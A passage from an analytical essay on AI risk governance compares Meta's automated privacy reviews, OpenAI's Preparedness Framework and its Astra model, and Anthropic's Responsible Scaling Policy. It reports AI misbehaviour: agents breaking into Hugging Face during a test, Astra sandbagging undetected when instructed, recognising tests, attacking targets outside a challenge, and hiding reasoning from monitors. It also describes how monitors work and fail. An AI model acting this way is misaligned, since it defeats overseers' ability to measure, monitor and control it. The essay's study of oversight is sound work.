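The software classes the project as low-risk and requires the team to let users switch the feature off and to delete location records after 30 days. The team meets both requirements and launches. A reviewer who read the proposal might have asked what would happen if an adult opened the app outside a school.

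Both answers were defensible, but together they removed the one step at which somebody could have questioned them. They also removed part of the written record, because a material change in how Meta uses people's information requires a Privacy Review Statement, and a team that doesn't recognise the change as material won't write one. The assessor would see the feature only as one entry in a quarterly list, which could have about 5,400 entries at 1,800 reviews a month.

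Human reviewers also depended on what product teams told them, and Protti writes that experts often spent hours gathering information and completing forms before a review could start. A team could give misleading answers to a reviewer as easily as on a questionnaire, but a reviewer can follow up when an answer sounds odd. Following up matters most for new kinds of risk, which Meta wants people to review but a questionnaire is likely to miss.

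A team's incentives make this worse. An engineer with a deadline and two defensible answers has a good reason to pick the one that avoids a manual review, much as a bank gains from rating its own model immaterial. But Meta counts privacy as a core component of performance evaluation for its engineering teams, which should reduce this incentive. How much it does so depends on how much weight managers give privacy compared with launch dates, and on whether anyone finds out when an answer was wrong.

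Meta could reduce the problem by using software to compare the questionnaire answers with the code and send the project to a person if they didn't match. For the photo app, the software would detect that a feature described as collecting nothing new reads location records and sends the result to strangers. This seems feasible because Meta already uses AI tools to find code that may break its rules. Meta could also send projects with "don't know" answers to a person, whereas Canada's questionnaire gives that answer the lowest risk score.

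Meta's update describes a sensible way to handle products that its hundreds of standard requirements don't cover. Senior experts decide the difficult cases, and Meta turns their decisions into new requirements. This applies the experts' good judgement to later products, but also their mistakes, just as coded checks for the EU AI Act would repeat any misreading of the law.

### What audit data would show

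Meta's audits could show whether quality has fallen, but the most obvious statistic, the share of instant decisions that were right, would be misleading. Suppose 200 of a month's 1,800 changes need an expert, and teams describe 20 of those 200 as low-risk. Experts then see 180 changes, and the other 1,620 get an instant decision. Only 20 of those 1,620 are in the wrong tier, so Meta could truthfully report that the software was right almost 99% of the time, even though one in ten of the risky changes skipped expert review.

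A small random audit could easily miss this. If experts rechecked 100 of the 1,620 decisions each month, they would find about one misclassified change on average, and in more than a quarter of months they would find none. Checking the projects whose answers disagree with their code would be more efficient. If 60 projects had such a mismatch and 15 of the 20 mistakes were among them, checking all 60 would find those 15, while 60 random checks would find fewer than one on average. Meta would still need the random sample to find the kinds of mistakes that the comparison misses.

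Several kinds of data would help, and each has its own trap.

| Data | Sign that quality fell | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' fresh reviews of past decisions | More missed risks in automated decisions than in the older manual ones | Experts disagree with each other about what counts as a risk |
| Questionnaire answers compared with code | More wrong answers, especially from teams close to a deadline | Some uses of data are hard to recognise in code |
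| Requirements tested after launch | More teams wrongly confirming that they met a requirement | A safeguard can work as written and still be inadequate |
| Serious incidents per 1,000 launches | A higher rate among automatically approved products of similar risk | Better detection raises the count, and some harms take years to appear |

The fresh reviews would be the most informative. The experts doing them should not know what the software or the earlier reviewer decided, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Two experts should independently review some of the same cases to measure how often they disagree. Meta should also publish separate results for youth protection and other sensitive areas, since thousands of harmless changes elsewhere could hide a decline in those areas.

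Meta probably still has the older decisions it would need for comparison. The order requires it to keep for five years the records that demonstrate compliance, so its privacy decisions from 2023 and 2024 should be available. Experts would need to review about 2,300 decisions from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of wrong decisions from 1% to 2%. At its current rate, Meta completes about 2,300 reviews in less than six weeks.

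Meta might be able to use the European exception as an easier test. If reviewers in Ireland examined a feature by hand while the rest of the world got an instant decision, Meta could count the risks that only the reviewers in Ireland found. In its internal announcement, Meta kept decisions in Ireland but did not promise manual review there, so the test would work only for features that people had examined.

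The incident reports that Meta already files would help less. The order requires Meta to notify the FTC and the assessor when it confirms that an outside company or developer probably obtained or used the data of 500 or more users in breach of Meta's terms. Meta must do so within 30 days of confirming it. The photo app could reveal a teenager's location to an adult without triggering such a report.

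## OpenAI: automated tests that call in expert review

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs automated tests to measure what a new model can do, and treats a high enough score as a reason to call in experts. At Meta, by contrast, a product team's answers to a questionnaire largely determine whether an expert looks at a project.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out this process. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three AI abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself.

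The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, but said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, which Constantin (2026) reported as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards from training to release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the second still applies.

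### From a score to a decision

OpenAI uses two kinds of capability test. Scalable evaluations are automated, and OpenAI runs them on every model the framework covers before release. Each evaluation has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Deep dives are slower and more expensive, and might involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model or running a laboratory study of whether it helps people handle real biological materials.

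OpenAI adopted this combination because it now releases improved models more often. It would struggle to repeat a laboratory study for each one, but it can easily rerun an automated test. Occasional in-depth studies show whether the automated tests still measure what they should.

| Step | Who acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | OpenAI's staff | A Capabilities Report with the scores and anything that affects how to read them |
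| Review of the model's abilities | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders | A finding that the model has or has not reached a threshold, or a request for a deep dive |
| Deep dive, if requested | Experts inside or outside OpenAI | More evidence for the advisory group |
| Review of the safeguards, if the model has reached a threshold | The Safety Advisory Group | A recommendation to release the model, test the safeguards further, or change the safeguards or the terms of release |
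| Final decision | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | Release or no release, and acceptance of any residual risk |

When a score is above the indicative threshold, the advisory group still has to judge whether the model is dangerous. It considers how good the test was, and it can skip the deep dive if the answer is already clear. The thresholds matter most when every score is below them, because the group may then conclude that the model is not dangerous without asking any experts.

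Suppose OpenAI tested 20 versions in a year, and experts would find two of them dangerous if they examined them all. A low threshold might send six versions to the experts, including both dangerous ones, so four of the deep dives would be unnecessary. A higher threshold might send only one, and the other dangerous version would be released without the safeguards it needed. Four unnecessary deep dives are a small drawback when the possible harm is thousands of deaths. The framework doesn't give numerical values for the indicative thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how cautious OpenAI has been.

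Small updates can avoid most of this process. If a model was below the lower danger level, a fine-tuned or compressed version of it normally needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe its abilities have risen significantly. OpenAI therefore has to suspect an increase before it runs the tests that would measure it.

### High and Critical capability

The framework has two danger levels: High capability, which significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical capability, which could create a new kind of threat.

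| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without people, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
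| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by achieving a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model with High capability must have security controls that make it hard to steal. If the capability is in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to the public. Before using a model with High cyber capability at large scale inside the company, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for.

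Critical capability requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. A model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous as soon as it exists, because it could attack from inside the company's own network. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards, and it wrote that for all three abilities it would halt further development until it had.

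### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in August 2026, to Astra, a model still in development. Based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity.

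The cautious "cannot rule out" standard works like a fail-closed gate, because OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous.

OpenAI published its firm judgement on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. It also found two V8 flaws that were not part of the test and used them in an attack.

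The test was small and narrow, covering twenty flaws in one program. It also mostly measured whether Astra could exploit flaws that somebody else had found, whereas the Critical level concerns unknown flaws in many systems. The expert-led assessments came closer to that definition. In a hardened browser, Astra found unknown flaws and built a web page that combined them to escape the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

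The experts still had to extrapolate, because the definition calls for attacks on "many" hardened systems and OpenAI describes attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also doesn't report how much guidance the experts gave. It seems reasonable to expect that a model that can attack two of the best-defended kinds of software can attack others, but that is a judgement about Astra that a score could not have established.

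### What followed for development and release

OpenAI's work had already slowed that summer because agents running on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, during an internal cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company having underestimated what the model could do. Any organisation that matches its safeguards to a system's measured ability faces this problem, because if it underestimates the system, it will also leave out the safeguard that might have revealed the mistake. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards it then used for public products would have prevented the break-in.

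After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The Astra finding led to further restrictions. From 7 August, the company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolation from the internet, and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI says the monitoring starts with small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false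 alarm.

That rule is also fail-closed, but it relies on people to stop the model. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, so an hour could pass before anyone does so, and an AI agent can do a lot in that time. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that versions of Astra must now pass alignment tests before staff can use them as coding agents. These tests check whether a model does what its developers intend and stays within the limits they set. Staff cannot use a version that fails, and a version that passes has only restricted use at first.

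OpenAI continued smaller-scale training of Astra under the stricter controls. Whether this satisfied its promise to halt development depends on when it had "specified" its Critical safeguards. By 1 September it had named two dangers the safeguards must cover, malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself, and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for both. But it worked out these requirements when it already had the model, although in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

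The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers, with members of a programme for defensive security work to follow. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that this restriction also stops some agencies and businesses from finding flaws they could have repaired.

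### Why a capability score can mislead

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench shows that the test is saturated, meaning that a much stronger model would get the same score. OpenAI can still use a saturated test to decide when to call in experts, but the result can't help those experts decide between High and Critical. OpenAI has retired other tests because of saturation, including two that measured whether hidden instructions in a document or search result could take control of a model.

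A score can also be too low, because it depends on the model's tools, the number of attempts and the wording of the instructions. OpenAI therefore tests versions that hardly ever refuse a dangerous request, at their highest settings and with the best available tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the model.

Suppose the indicative threshold is 70% and a model scores 62% in March. In June, someone publishes a tool that lets the model check and correct its own attacks, and with that tool it would score 75%. The model hasn't changed, so a pipeline that tests only new versions would not retest it. OpenAI commits to following such developments and reassessing its tests "as needed", but the framework sets no schedule for retesting models already in use.

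Ordinary mistakes also affect scores. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it hid its ability in an automated test, its score could stay below the threshold and no expert would investigate. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can either find a test that overcomes the sandbagging or assume that the model is as capable as a cautious estimate allows, but neither helps unless somebody suspects sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it.

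### Models that recognise a test

Even a model that doesn't hide its abilities may behave differently when it notices a test. This matters more for the tests of whether Astra can be trusted than for its cyber rating, since the attacks it built worked. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real tasks but never when it notices a test. If it notices half of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.5%, and if it notices all of them, the rate is zero.

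Researchers usually measure test recognition by counting how often the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, mentions that the model may be in a test. The Astra system card includes two such measurements, one by OpenAI and one by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

| Setting | Model | Runs in which the model mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real coding work at OpenAI | Several models | 0.76% |
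| OpenAI's simulation of that work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's simulation of that work | Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | Astra, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

For its simulation, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each redo the last step. Another language model simulated the computer's responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without permission, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53%. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, the drop was about 57%. That is mildly reassuring, because Astra's lower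 rate did not depend on the tasks it openly recognised as tests.

Apollo's scenarios were more contrived, which probably explains much of the higher rate. In one of them, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

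Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could get hurt, the result is weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. The institute doesn't yet know whether that was the reason.

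All these counts miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. This is a growing concern because Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. In one experiment, merely telling it that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write much less.

OpenAI released Astra despite this decline because its alignment tests suggested that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. But Astra may be recognising those tests, so the company's main argument for accepting weaker monitoring rests partly on evidence that is harder to trust. A monitor that sees only a model's actions can still catch very destructive ones, such as deleting a database, but it would have much more trouble telling deliberate underperformance from a genuine failure. OpenAI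 acknowledges that if its next models show a similar decline, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Who has the last word

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considers the second version better structured than the first but objects that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The review argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment without that requirement.

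The Astra figures illustrate the objection. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% may be acceptable, since the test was deliberately hard and other software also screens requests. But OpenAI hasn't published a minimum score, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra passed, or by how much.

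Critics also object that OpenAI's leaders can overrule their advisers. The leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can reject its recommendations or decide without it. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster" a decision by withholding its advice. US bank regulators expected a model's validators to have enough influence to get the model changed, whereas OpenAI's advisers depend on the leadership to act on their advice. OpenAI's public announcements about Astra do not mention what the group recommended.

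One argument for this arrangement is that somebody has to accept the residual risk, and OpenAI at least names that person, which Article 9 of the EU AI Act does not. A committee of OpenAI's board can also demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. How well this oversight works depends on whether the board hears about a disagreement in time and whether OpenAI keeps enough experts to produce independent evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute about this expertise. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while the company maintains that the team still exists.

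The most contentious clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have increased the overall risk, so its own safeguards could no longer reduce that risk by as much. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must then ensure that lowering the requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with information to support that claim.

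OpenAI presents the last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, but it would be weak protection by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, because a second widely used model with poor safeguards gives attackers another tool and many more chances. But OpenAI would make that assessment itself, at a time when a competitor had just gained an advantage.

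OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its August and September announcements about Astra. If it did invoke the clause, outsiders would find out, as long as the company kept to its own conditions.

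## Anthropic: from fixed thresholds to judged risk

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used to have a system much like OpenAI's. If a model reached a set level of ability, the company had to have specific safeguards in place before continuing. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up much of that system. It still lists dangerous abilities, but it now publishes regular reports on how much risk its models pose, and its leaders decide whether the benefits justify that risk.

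### Ability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a person with basic training to make a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe the harm may be. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

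A company can test a model's abilities by giving it tasks, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether the safeguards stop them, and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues observed that AI companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was.

A company can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold by deciding how much risk is acceptable, mapping how a capability could lead to harm, and finding the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. In an example with invented numbers, a company decides that its model may add no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack. It estimates that 20 groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack.

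| What the model can do | Added chance of success for each group | Added yearly chance of an attack without safeguards | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain textbook biology | 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 | None |
| Find out why a laboratory procedure failed | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 50 | 99.5% |

The company would set its capability threshold at the second ability and require safeguards that stop at least 99.5% of the groups. But if there were 100 such groups instead of 20, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9%. The company can't easily find out how many such groups exist, because governments hold most of the intelligence about possible attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

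The first step is also a moral choice. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, regulators in different industries and countries accept a yearly chance of anywhere from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such a limit for AI.

### Nine versions of a promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was a set of if-then commitments, in which more capable models required stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. The policy described the first few levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly blank, to be filled in later.

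| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Dangerous abilities trigger set safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A reasoned case replaces tests chosen in advance, and AI research gets its own threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The AI research threshold becomes two separate levels |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | AI Safety Level 3 no longer requires protection against sophisticated insiders |
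| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry and introduces Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An outside trust can request external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic revises the AI research threshold again |

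The rules had started to loosen well before 2026. Version 2.0 replaced the requirement to run tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In the same update, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.

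Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. For each dangerous ability, the policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the second column, for example, a developer whose AI can automate AI research should make a strong argument that even thieves backed by a powerful state couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. For the same ability, Anthropic plans to research better security, log all critical development work, examine Claude's behaviour and publish what it finds. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

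Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still the current version on the company's policy page in early December. It still requires Anthropic to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic must match their safeguards or wait. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has a clause that allows weaker safeguards when a competitor is careless.

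### Why Anthropic gave up fixed rules

Anthropic (2026) gave two main reasons when it announced the rewrite. The first was that the tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

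The same thing happened with AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, but added that the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Ambiguous tests alone don't justify abandoning a fixed rule, because the rule can fail closed and treat any model that might have crossed the threshold as if it had. OpenAI handled Astra this way, and Anthropic had also introduced safeguards as a precaution in unclear cases. This approach works as long as the company can provide the safeguards, but if nobody can, the rule requires an open-ended pause.

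Anthropic's second reason is that one company can't do enough alone. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

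The strength of this argument depends on how the other developers respond. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from five points to four. The total rises above five only if the pause increases the other four's combined risk by more than one point, for example because they take over its customers and have less safety research to draw on. Anthropic gives no estimate of this effect and acknowledges that the situation hasn't arisen yet.

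Koessler and colleagues had described the danger in this reasoning two years earlier. If every company measures its own risk against the risk it expects from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring its reports to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

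### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report. They also decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether development and release can continue.

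The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, usually see the report only after that decision. But they must approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

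The policy contains no figure for acceptable risk. Each report has to explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. The expected-cost rule for the credit chatbot makes the same comparison, but with numbers. In the reports, Anthropic rates risks in words such as "very low" and "low", so a reader can't tell whether "low" means one in 100 or one in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries hardly ever set limits in words alone.

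An external review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, but the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

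Anthropic has also invited reviews that the policy didn't require. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, the section had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response.

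The terms of these reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on the report itself, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. But reviewers who know that the company can stop publication may still soften their criticism.

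### When AI speeds up AI research

The AI research threshold is the clearest test of the new system, because Anthropic has now crossed it. The company worries that if AI greatly accelerated AI research, every other dangerous ability could follow too quickly for anyone to prepare safeguards.

Under version 3.4, either of two developments would cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, so that even greater acceleration seems likely.

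Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective. Making researchers twice as productive might not achieve that, because they may still have to wait for experiments to finish. International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development and that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Because experiments can still hold up progress, neither figure shows how much faster the models improved.

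The July revision excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if research would have slowed to half its old speed without AI, and AI restores the old speed, then AI has doubled the speed relative to what it would have been, but the threshold isn't met. Anthropic reasons that progress in this case might continue at a steady rate.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because its best tests had become too easy for the models. The public version stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In it, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was a factor of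 just under 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read both versions and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold and concluded that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

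The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but the threshold is 2. Although Anthropic's staff thought the company might be above it, a reader of the public version would have thought the company was safely below.

On the same day, METR published a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate over the previous year and a half.

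| Estimate | Rate of progress, compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from benchmark scores | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. But the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

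These figures support Anthropic's complaint about fixed rules. With a threshold of 2, the company would have been below the limit if the gate used the main estimate, but above it if a more cautious gate used the top of the confidence interval. Choosing between those gates requires a judgement about risk.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is sensible if faster AI research is dangerous, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

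On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. A day earlier, it had judged, with acknowledged uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

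Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. It is also unclear whether external review was compulsory, because that rule applies when a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had judged that its newest model had not. Anthropic's plan for this threshold does include a review by at least one independent expert.

### Can a company judge its own risk?

The main objection to the new policy is that a developer that judges its own risk can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised the definition of the AI research threshold twice in the five months after the rewrite. The second revision, which excluded steady progress, took effect five weeks before the company published a report placing itself just below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and approve the Risk Reports, though the board has to approve any change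 to the policy.

In its defence, Anthropic says that it publishes every change with its reasons, and that the threshold, which is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its conduct in November also counts against the suspicion. If it had wanted to stay below the threshold, it could have cited Mythos 5.2 and METR's lower estimates. Instead it declared the threshold met based on a forecast, just before selling shares to the public. But it did so only after METR's criticism, so this isn't strong evidence of what it would have done without an outside reviewer.

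Fixed thresholds wouldn't have removed the problem, because Anthropic wrote the old rules too and replaced them before it reached the highest levels. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance stops a company from deciding later that the risk it finds is acceptable. But a preset limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. The August report fits that concern, since the public wording was on the side of 2 that suited Anthropic.

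Some critics have still come to value the reports. Thezvi was sceptical at first but now thinks Anthropic discloses a lot of new and sometimes alarming information it could have kept to itself. Under an if-then rule, the public would have learned only whether a model had crossed a threshold.

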